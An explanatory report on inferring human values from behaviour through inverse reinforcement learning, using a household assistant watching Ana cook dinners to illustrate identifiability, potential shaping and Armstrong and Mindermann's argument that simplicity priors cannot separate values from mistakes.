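# Inferring human values from limited behavioural data

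## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means reasoning backwards from what people do to what they want. Economists have done this for decades with records of purchases and journeys. Machine-learning researchers have done it since about 2000, hoping that a robot or program could pursue a person's goals without anyone having to write them down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they have arrived at similar mathematics and the same obstacle. Several sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so a system that acts on inferred values acts on one of the possible explanations, including the parts of it that the behaviour gives no evidence about.

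### A hundred dinners

Suppose a household assistant program with access to Ana's kitchen camera and shopping account records how she plans and cooks dinner on 100 evenings. Her planning is visible every evening. For example, she soaks beans the night before and starts the rice before the vegetables so that both are served hot. She also takes care never to serve peanuts to a friend who is allergic to them, but he comes to dinner on only one of the 100 evenings or, in a second version of the example, on none.

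The formal vocabulary of the field fits this kitchen well enough. Researchers describe the setting as a Markov decision process: a list of states (what is in the fridge, who is coming, what time it is), a list of actions, and the chances that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that says which action Ana takes, or how likely each action is, in each state. With leftover rice in the fridge on a weeknight, say, she makes fried rice eight times in ten. A *reward function* scores states or actions. Hers might give 3 points for a dinner that everyone enjoys, take off 1 for every ten euros spent, and take off 100 for a guest in hospital. A perfectly rational Ana would follow the policy with the highest expected total,

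E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody is perfectly rational, so the theory also needs a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the planner as a function p, with p(R) = π, where R is the reward function and π is the policy. A careful cook and a forgetful one can share the same R but serve different dinners because their planners differ. The usual model of human planning is "noisy rationality", in which the person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Ana is choosing between a curry worth 2 to her and an omelette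 worth 1, she cooks the curry about 73% of the time.

The reward function is only a stand-in for what someone values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rewards such methods learn generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles. For example, a score of minus 100 for a guest in hospital doesn't show whether Ana acts from kindness or from fear of a lawsuit.

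*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Ng and Russell, who introduced the method in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal. They intended the method for teaching a machine a skill and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. *Imitation learning* means training a system to predict, and then reproduce, what a person would do. It needs a record of states and actions, but it doesn't need to assume that the actions were good. From Ana's 100 evenings, an imitator learns that she makes fried rice when there is leftover rice, while an IRL system tries to learn that she dislikes waste.

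### Why not simply copy her?

Copying is simpler, and for many jobs a good prediction of what someone will do is enough. One argument for inferring values instead is brevity. A policy has to cover every combination of fridge, guest list and hour, and twenty ingredients that may or may not be in the fridge already make more than a million combinations. A handful of scores might account for the choices in all of them. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining how a self-driving car could learn from human drivers. Even a short reward function can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses driving as its example, because a programmer would struggle to specify exactly how a driver's many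 aims trade off. Some reward functions are also very long. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, on Google Maps trips, has a reward function with 360 million parameters.

The second argument is that values still help predict choices in new settings where rules of behaviour may not. If Ana moves to a flat with an oven and no hob, a rule about when to put the wok on is useless, but we can still use her liking for cheap, hot dinners that everyone enjoys to rank the options. Economists rely heavily on this. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so it has little past data for predicting the effect of a lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what car buyers wanted under the high tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. Google Maps used the preferences behind 110 million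 recorded trips to recommend routes, and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

That second argument is weak because it assumes that the learner has found the right reward function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on how people choose routes and daily activities, and warns that a learner can match observed paths without recovering people's preferences. A reward function that reproduces today's traffic may give poor predictions once a city adds a toll or closes a bridge. The review found only limited evidence of transfer from one road network to another.

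Finally, someone may want the machine to do better than the person it watched. If Ana burns the onions one evening in ten, a faithful imitator will too. A system that has inferred she wants them golden can turn down the heat. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire with showing, in 2007, that a learner can sometimes find a policy that outperforms the human demonstrator's. But to improve on Ana, the system must identify which of her habits are errors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this requires understanding how people are biased, which seems very hard to learn even from infinite data.

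### How evidence moves the weights

A learner that reasons by probability starts with a list of hypotheses about Ana and a weight for each. A *simplicity prior* is a starting weighting that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the standard version, a description of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n flips of a fair coin would spell it out, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s, using computer programs as the descriptions. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the technical condition that keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1, which is that no valid program may be the beginning of another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that nobody can compute the full version, and that a different language gives a different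 prior, because the length of a description depends on the language. The lengths below are therefore only illustrative.

The *posterior* is the weighting after the learner has taken the data into account. To compute it, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then divides each result by the total so that the new weights add up to 1 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

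Two hypotheses could describe how Ana plans her dinners. The first, that she considers only taste and cost, takes 10 bits to describe. The second, that she also keeps peanuts away from her friend, takes 13 bits. Their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of the first. Suppose half of the dinners Ana would otherwise cook contain peanuts. Then her friend comes, and she serves a dinner without any.

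| | Taste and cost only | Taste, cost and the friend's allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 10 bits | 13 bits |
| Prior | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Chance of a peanut-free dinner that evening | 1/2 | 1 |
| Prior times chance | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Posterior | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The assistant has now watched Ana protect her friend, but it still assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that she does not care about his allergy. Each further dinner like this would double the odds that she cares. After three in total, the two hypotheses would be equally likely, and after ten, the odds would be 128 to 1 that she cares. The other 99 evenings don't change the odds, because the friend was not there and whatever Ana cooked was equally probable under both hypotheses.

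The assistant can learn sooner whether Ana plans. Suppose the dishes finish together nine evenings in ten if she plans, and three in ten if she starts the pots in any order. Each evening they do finish together multiplies the odds that she plans by three. Even if "Ana plans" took 20 more bits to describe than "Ana doesn't", making the starting odds about a million to one against it, 13 such evenings in a row would overcome them. By the end of the second week the assistant can be fairly sure that Ana plans, though it may still be wrong about her friend's safety on day 100.

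The worry depends on the numbers chosen. If nine in ten of Ana's usual dinners contained peanuts, a single peanut-free dinner with the friend would be surprising enough to raise the probability of the care hypothesis from 11% to 56%. A rare observation can favour a hypothesis despite its long description if the observation is hard to explain in any other way.

### Three kinds of doubt

The doubt that remains after 100 evenings can have different causes, which need different remedies. The three labels below are this report's own classification.

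When the friend has come to dinner only once, the assistant's doubt about values is *finite-sample ambiguity*, meaning that more observations of the same kind would remove it. Nine more dinners with him would mostly settle the question.

When he has never come, the doubt is *coverage ambiguity*, and only observations from situations not yet sampled would remove it. The arithmetic is easiest to see if the reward function is a weighted sum of features, the form that *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses for robots that learn from people:

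R = w₁ × taste + w₂ × cost + w₃ × (peanuts served to the friend).

The third feature is zero on all 100 evenings, so w₃ does not affect any score. A weight of minus 100 fits the record exactly as well as 0 or plus 100, and a thousand more evenings without the friend would not change that. Real demonstrations have similar gaps for ordinary reasons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lists teachers' limited attention, movements that are physically difficult, and training settings where the relevant case never comes up.

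Which of these two kinds of doubt applies depends on which evenings the assistant can record. If the friend visits Ana once a year, the assistant can resolve the doubt by recording for long enough. But if she only ever meets him in restaurants, no amount of footage from her kitchen will help.

*Structural ambiguity* is doubt that no amount of observed behaviour would remove. Suppose the friend comes to dinner a thousand times, and on 20 of those evenings Ana serves a salad dressing that contains peanut oil. Perhaps she would give up any dressing to keep him safe but failed to read the label those 20 times. Or perhaps she weighs his safety against the taste of the dressing, and on those evenings she chose the taste. The two explanations involve different reward functions and different planners but yield the same policy. An assistant that could predict every dinner perfectly would still not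 know whether to leave the oil out. Armstrong and Mindermann's whole argument assumes that the learner already knows the human's policy perfectly, so further observation cannot teach it anything.

If Ana looked horrified on finding the bottle, that would not by itself show she had made a mistake, because her horror is more behaviour to interpret. She might instead be embarrassed at being found out. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake that behaviour alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, mostly without noticing. Some structural ambiguity would remain even if Ana never made a mistake, because certain reward functions, such as two that differ only by a constant, lead a perfect planner to the same actions.

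Other papers divide the subject differently. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that a person behaves optimally, and separates the "representational" doubt that comes from rescaling a reward function from the "experimental" doubt that watching the person in other environments can resolve. Experimental doubt corresponds to coverage ambiguity. Representational doubt is structural, as is the doubt about mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann add. Neither scheme includes finite-sample ambiguity, because both start with the complete policy.

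A record of behaviour might establish that Ana is a planner without showing what she plans for. David Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that it is dangerous if a capable system fills that gap with the simplest account that fits. This danger seems implausible to Cohen and Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025).

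## Why do different values produce the same behaviour?

Suppose Ana plans perfectly, and the assistant knows exactly what she would do in every state of her kitchen. The assistant still can't work out her reward function, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal.

The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which gives every policy an expected total of zero and so makes every policy optimal, including Ana's. Ng and Russell dealt with this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes the complete set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward belongs to the set for Ana's policy if, in each state, the action she takes leads to an expected total at least as high as any alternative would. A reward of zero meets this condition because all actions tie.

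Ana's behaviour would also be optimal under a reward function that gives her one point whenever she does what her policy prescribes and nothing otherwise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give both kinds of example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They trace the question back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises.

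Researchers can rule out such answers by adding requirements. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so that no action could be rewarded for its own sake, and then looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. But the researchers choose these requirements, and Ana's behaviour provides no evidence for them. Other, much more plausible rewards also fit her behaviour equally well and imply that she likes and dislikes quite different things.

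### Payments that cancel out

The best-known family of reward changes that leave behaviour the same comes from work on how to give a learning machine helpful hints, in the form of extra rewards, without changing what it ends up doing. If a programmer rewards a robot for every step towards a door but doesn't penalise it for steps away, the robot can keep collecting rewards by walking back and forth. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in such schemes to hints that lacked a particular form, and showed that hints with that form don't change which behaviour is best.

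To build a safe hint, the programmer picks any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor (β in the formula for Ana's expected total; papers on this subject usually write γ). Researchers call this *potential shaping*. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra payments add up to

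[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the term with γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Every path that starts in s₀ therefore gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best path stays the same.

Potential-based shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes that are safe in general. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can make the machine behave worse by the original standard, unless the programmer knows more about the environment. This is reassuring for a programmer who wants to add hints to the reward, but it is a problem for anyone inferring a reward from behaviour, because every choice of potential gives a shaped reward that produces the same behaviour.

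A two-room example shows what this can lead to. A person is in room A, where staying gives a reward of 1 per step. Going through the door gives 0 and leads to room B, where the reward is 0 for ever. Here γ is 0.9, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, one step | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
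| Each step spent in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Total for staying in A for ever | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | 10 |
| Total for going to B | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |

The two sets of scores describe people with different values. The first person likes room A and is indifferent to the door and room B. The second values walking through the door nine times as much as a step in A, and dislikes being in B. Both stay in A because, for each of them, staying is better than leaving by exactly 10.

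Now someone locks the door, so that trying to go leaves the person in A. Under the original reward, staying for ever is still worth 10, and pushing at the door for ever is worth 0. But if a machine has learned the shaped reward and stored it as a fixed score for each action in each state, it earns 9 for each push, or 90 in total, compared with 10 for staying. The machine would have matched the person perfectly until the door was locked, and would then push at it for ever.

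In B, the 9 made sense only together with the losses that followed it, and with the door locked, those losses never occur. If the machine had kept the potential itself and recalculated the reward for the new destination, a push would have earned 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and staying would have been the better choice. This doesn't conflict with the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved for every environment, because that guarantee covers rewards that depend on where the person ends up, while the machine's stored reward depended only on what the person did.

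### What a complete record leaves open

Much of the recent theory assumes a *soft-optimal* demonstrator, which extends the noisy rationality in the curry and omelette example to long-run plans. The demonstrator looks ahead and applies the same exponential rule to each action's long-run value divided by a noise level λ.

The noise helps the learner. A perfect planner in room A never goes to B, which shows that staying is better but not by how much. A soft-optimal person with a noise level of 1 goes through the door about once in 22,000 choices, and from that frequency a learner can calculate that staying is better by 10. But the learner has to know the noise level. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a learner can't separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise by observing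 behaviour, so researchers usually set the noise level to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

But the person would also go once in 22,000 choices under the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom is left. Take a policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and suppose the learner knows this policy completely, along with γ, λ and the way the environment works. Now pick any number v(s) you like for each state. There is exactly one reward function for which the policy is soft-optimal and v(s) is the long-run value of being in state s:

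r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The observed behaviour determines the term with the logarithm but not v. In the two rooms, setting v(A) to 10 and v(B) to 0 recovers the original reward, up to a rounding error, and changing v(B) to −10 gives the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues also offer a counting argument. In a kitchen with 1,000 states and five possible actions in each, there are 5,000 scores to find. The five probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only four independent numbers per state, or 4,000 in all. That leaves 1,000 unknowns, one for each state.

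Kang (2026) restates the result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*: two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. This holds "regardless of how rich the data is". Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result in 2002 for the models economists use.

The theorem makes sense because behaviour shows how attractive an action is compared with the others available in the same state, but not how much of that attraction comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward. Suppose Ana soaks beans the night before she makes a curry. Soaking costs her 1 point of effort and the curry gives her 5 points the next day, so with a discount factor of 0.9, soaking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Adding a potential of 5 to the state "beans soaked" and 0 to the others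 produces a second version of Ana, who gets 3.5 points from the soaking itself, nothing from the curry, and a loss of 5 if she throws soaked beans away. Both versions soak the beans, cook them and waste none. But if they were given a tin of ready-cooked beans, only the Ana who likes curry would have a reason to open it.

In the extreme case, v is zero everywhere. The score of each action is then λ times the logarithm of how often Ana takes it, and her behaviour can be explained without foresight. Van der Laan and colleagues call this a particularly simple member of the set of rewards that fit. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make the same choice by assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead. Applied to Ana, such a method would infer that she enjoys soaking beans.

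So far the learner has known the policy in every state, but a learner that watches real behaviour sees only the states that come up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove which changes to the reward such a learner cannot detect, for tasks of a fixed length that may have infinitely many states and actions. Adding a function h to the reward leaves the probabilities of the soft-optimal demonstrator's paths unchanged if and only if h is the sum of a potential-shaping term and a function that is zero on every state-action pair the demonstrator reaches (strictly, on all of them except a set with probability zero). This second function can take any value on the pairs the demonstrator never reaches.

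These free values, such as the score for serving peanuts to a friend who never comes to dinner, are coverage ambiguity. The potential is structural ambiguity as long as the kitchen stays the same, because even a million more evenings there would show the same policy and leave the same free number for each state. A different environment can reveal more. For example, someone who watched the person in room A after the door was locked would soon learn whether the attraction was pushing at doors. Cao and colleagues prove that, at least for soft-optimal demonstrators, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can fix a reward on states and actions up to an added constant. No change of environment can remove that constant, but it doesn't affect choices in a task that never ends.

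A demonstrator who never errs leaves even more possible rewards open, because she never tries her worse options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward in places she could visit but doesn't can be almost anything, provided that the penalty for getting there is large enough to explain why she stays away. If the person in room A never goes through the door, the learner can suppose that room B gives a reward of 100 per step, as long as it also supposes that going through the door carries a penalty of more than 890. A soft-optimal person would eventually enter B. But at odds of one in 22,000 per choice, the chance that she does so in a record of 100 choices is below half a percent, so in a short record she looks just like the perfect planner.

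### When the ambiguity is harmless

None of this matters if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the question someone wants to ask. Skalse and colleagues build their analysis on that idea. They take a source of data, work out which rewards it can't tell apart, and then check whether the differences between those rewards affect a particular use. The two rooms show how much depends on the use:

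| Question | Answer from the original reward | Answer from the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best plan in A with the door open? | Stay | Stay |
| How much better is staying than going? | 10 | 10 |
| How good is it to be in B? | 0 | −10 |
| What is the best plan in A with the door locked? | Stay | Go |

Skalse and colleagues find that almost every data source they examined, despite its ambiguity, is enough to find the best plan in the environment where the learner collected its data. The notable exception is a set of error-free comparisons, in which someone reliably says which of two paths is better. These comparisons rank the paths but don't show how much better one is than another. If Ana always prefers curry to an omelette and an omelette to toast, the assistant still can't tell whether she would take a guaranteed omelette over a coin flip between curry and toast. Noisy comparisons,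 like soft-optimal behaviour, can do better because near-ties produce more errors, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. This only works if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the learner has unlimited data.

Comparing two policies in the same environment is also safe, because shaping changes both totals by the same amount. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate how much a decision-maker would gain or lose by following a different rule, without identifying the true reward. They replace the unknown reward with the logarithm of each action's observed probability. In the two rooms, this gives a total of about 0 for staying and about −10 for going, again a difference of 10.

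This preserves one reason for inferring Ana's values instead of copying her. If her lapses follow the soft-optimal formula, all the rewards that fit her behaviour lead to the same error-free policy in her present kitchen, so the assistant can avoid burning the onions without knowing which reward is hers. The condition is demanding, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or noisy in the way the models assume.

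The hope that values will carry over to a new flat is harder to justify. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their past decisions can fail to predict the effect of the change.

It might seem that the locked door is an unfairly drastic change, or that the machine's real error was to attach its score to the action and ignore the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that neither correction solves the problem. Let the learned reward depend on the next state as well, and suppose the door sticks 1% of the time, leaving the person in A. The true reward for trying the door is 0 whether it opens or sticks. Behaviour depends only on the average over the two outcomes, so the learner could equally well believe that an open door costs 1,000 and a stuck one pays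 99,000:

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 99,000 = 0.

Then the hinge rusts a little and the door sticks 2% of the time. The average becomes

0.98 × (−1,000) + 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,000,

and trying the door now looks a thousand times better than a step spent in A. With larger or smaller numbers in place of the 1,000 and the 99,000, the average after the change could come out at any value whatever. The general theorem has the same form. Wherever an action's chances of leading to each next state differ at all between the old environment and the new one, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action any average score one cares to name in the new environment.

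The theorem depends on allowing rewards that vary with the next state. It also proves only that such a reward is among those that fit, not that a learner would choose it. A reward of 99,000 for a stuck door would be strange for anyone to have, and a learner that initially favours simpler rewards would give it very little weight. The shaped reward with scores of 1, 9 and −1 is much less strange, so there would have to be some other reason to reject it.

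## Why does the simplest explanation not settle which values are right?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and a learner with a simplicity prior likewise favours simpler reward functions. That is enough to reject a reward of 99,000 for a stuck door. But in the examples so far, the person either plans perfectly or errs according to a known formula. Real people forget, put things off and misread labels, so a learner has to work out Ana's mistakes along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations of both together include some that get her values completely wrong.

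### One equation, two unknowns

Ana's planner p turns her reward function R into her policy π, written p(R) = π. The learner observes only π. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name the first. Any number could be the first, because the second can make up the difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the equivalent for planners. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. So even a complete record of Ana's dinners doesn't rule out any reward function, including one that rewards poisoning her friend, since she might be very bad at pursuing it.

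The same point holds for a learner that reasons by probability. The chance of seeing π if Ana's reward function is R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

a sum over all possible planners, where P(p) is the weight that the learner gives each planner at the start. Someone has to choose those weights before the learner can compare one reward function with another. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without further assumptions.

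Economists have a similar pair of unknowns. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, a choice depends on what a person wants and on what she believes each action will lead to. One way to separate the two is to assume that her beliefs match the real probabilities. Sometimes researchers can instead assume what she wants and infer her beliefs. For a player who is serving, for example, they count winning the game as 1 and losing it as 0.

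How much an observer can infer about someone's values depends on what it assumes about their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero as she practises, it can in general infer only her preferred action in each state. If it assumes she is noisily rational, it can infer much more, with a limit on the error in the whole inferred reward function. But a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

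If a machine assumes nothing, then whatever plan it chooses, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour gives that plan at least half of the worst possible regret. A plan's *regret* is the best available total reward minus the total the plan achieves. Suppose each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that totals lie between −10 and 10, and take a reward function R under which both extremes are possible. A plan that scores x under R scores −x under −R, the same function with every sign reversed. The best plan scores 10 in either case, so the regret is 10 − x under R and 10 + x under −R. These add up to 20, the worst possible regret, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

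Armstrong and Mindermann take this half-maximal bound from work by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. For that reason, an anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in the bound and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead. Mathematicians call such results "no-free-lunch" theorems because no method succeeds without assumptions. The usual response is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The paper's main contribution is the claim that this assumption doesn't solve the problem here.

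### Three explanations that fit every dinner

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs directly from the policy and call them degenerate. Written out for Ana, they are:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs Ana's actual policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever Ana does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
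| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever Ana does in each state, 0 for anything else | She does exactly what she doesn't want |

When Ana has leftover rice in the evening, she makes fried rice. The indifferent planner always makes fried rice in that state. Under the greedy pair, fried rice scores 1 and every other dish scores 0, so the planner picks fried rice. Under the anti-greedy pair, fried rice scores −1 and every other dish scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score, which is again fried rice. All three pairs agree in every state, including states Ana has never been in, because each contains her complete policy, so observing more of her behaviour can't show which pair is right.

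In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong describes people under the three pairs as always fully rational, always fully anti-rational, or having no preferences at all. Hardly anyone would believe any of these about Ana. The question is whether a simplicity prior would rule them out too.

### Counting the bits

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps.

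1. Start with the shortest pair that fits Ana's behaviour, whatever it is. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into her policy.
2. From the policy, a few more short instructions produce each degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the program wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it writes a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, then adds a loop that finds the highest score. For the anti-greedy pair, it also reverses both signs.

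If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 300, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,300 bits. The 300 doesn't grow with the complexity of Ana's life. Armstrong and Mindermann call it c, and they prove that each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

The proof holds only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language where the single symbol 0 stands for Ana's true pair and everything else takes billions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

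Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Limiting the length of the reward function alone leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as short as possible. Limiting the length of the planner alone leaves the greedy pair. If the planner and the reward function must be about equally long, a program can combine the degenerate pairs, for example by making Ana indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

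Penalising slow programs might not rule out the greedy or indifferent pair. The greedy planner has to score every available action, so it runs Ana's policy five times to choose among five dishes. But if it can read the reward function's code, it can detect that the code just encodes the policy, and run the policy once. The indifferent pair is already fast, so the penalty would have little effect on it.

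### Is the true pair longer?

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are short, but Ana's true pair might be just as short or shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer. They call this a conjecture and their arguments for it "mostly qualitative", because a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the problem.

Their first argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify how far Ana falls short of her own values in every state. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to get the size of the effect right and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail. Ana makes no mistakes under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and under the anti-greedy pair she loses exactly 1 point at every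 step.

They also argue that the extra detail isn't in the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

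The weak point is the assumption that whatever contains more information takes longer to write down. The law of gravity answers questions that a table of a planet's positions doesn't, such as where the planet would go if something pushed it, yet the law is much shorter than the table. Ana's dinners come from a brain in which something like wanting and something like planning interact, so her true pair might be the shortest way to generate her policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they contain the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would be to write out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann can reply that nobody has found a short route from behaviour to biases, but nobody has had a complete human policy to search, or the computing power to search it.

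The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the no-free-lunch result also asked Armstrong and Mindermann for more rigorous support for their assumption that facts about bias add several times as many bits as the constant. Their draft set no upper limit on the constant. The reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

The size of the constant matters because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If Ana's true pair is the shortest and the degenerate pairs are 300 bits longer, each degenerate pair starts with 2⁻³⁰⁰ times the true pair's weight, so the theorem about degenerate pairs is correct but has no practical effect. If the true pair is 10,000 bits longer than the degenerate pairs, the learner will give it effectively no weight.

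More data won't help in either case, because all the pairs predict the same evenings and so the odds between them never change.

### The same Ana with the signs reversed

A second theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both Ana's true planner and her true reward function R gives a new pair. The new planner does with −R exactly what the old one did with R, so the new pair produces the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that its complexity is also within c bits of the true pair's.

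A simplicity prior could still favour the true pair, by about a thousand to one, if the reversal added ten bits. But the reversal may add none. A programmer can write Ana's concern for her friend as a score of −100 for serving him peanuts, with an instruction to find the highest total, or as a penalty of 100, with an instruction to find the lowest. Which program is shorter depends on whether the language has a built-in routine for maximising or for minimising. Both programs describe the same Ana, but a machine that mistakes the penalty for her reward function and maximises it will serve the peanuts.

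Opposite values can explain the same action even when a person is trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and expects to win because of the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob, expects to lose because he seems so confident, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. We could probably tell which goal Alice has by watching her in other situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret other people.

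### Acting on the wrong pair

The harm depends on which wrong pair the machine learns. Suppose the friend is coming to dinner and the assistant can cook a peanut-free curry worth 2 to Ana, a peanut-free omelette worth 1, or peanut noodles worth −100. Ana would cook the curry. The assistant cooks whichever dish scores highest under the reward function it has learned.

| Learned reward function | What the assistant may cook | Regret by Ana's true values |
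|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Any of the three | 0, 1 or 102 |
| 1 for whatever Ana does | Curry | 0 |
| −1 for whatever Ana does | Omelette or noodles | 1 or 102 |
| Ana's true reward with the sign reversed | Noodles | 102 |

The reward from the greedy pair is fairly safe, because an assistant that maximises it imitates Ana. The assistant would copy her mistakes too, including the peanut oil in the salad dressing. The reversed reward is far worse, because it makes the assistant look for the dinner Ana would hate most.

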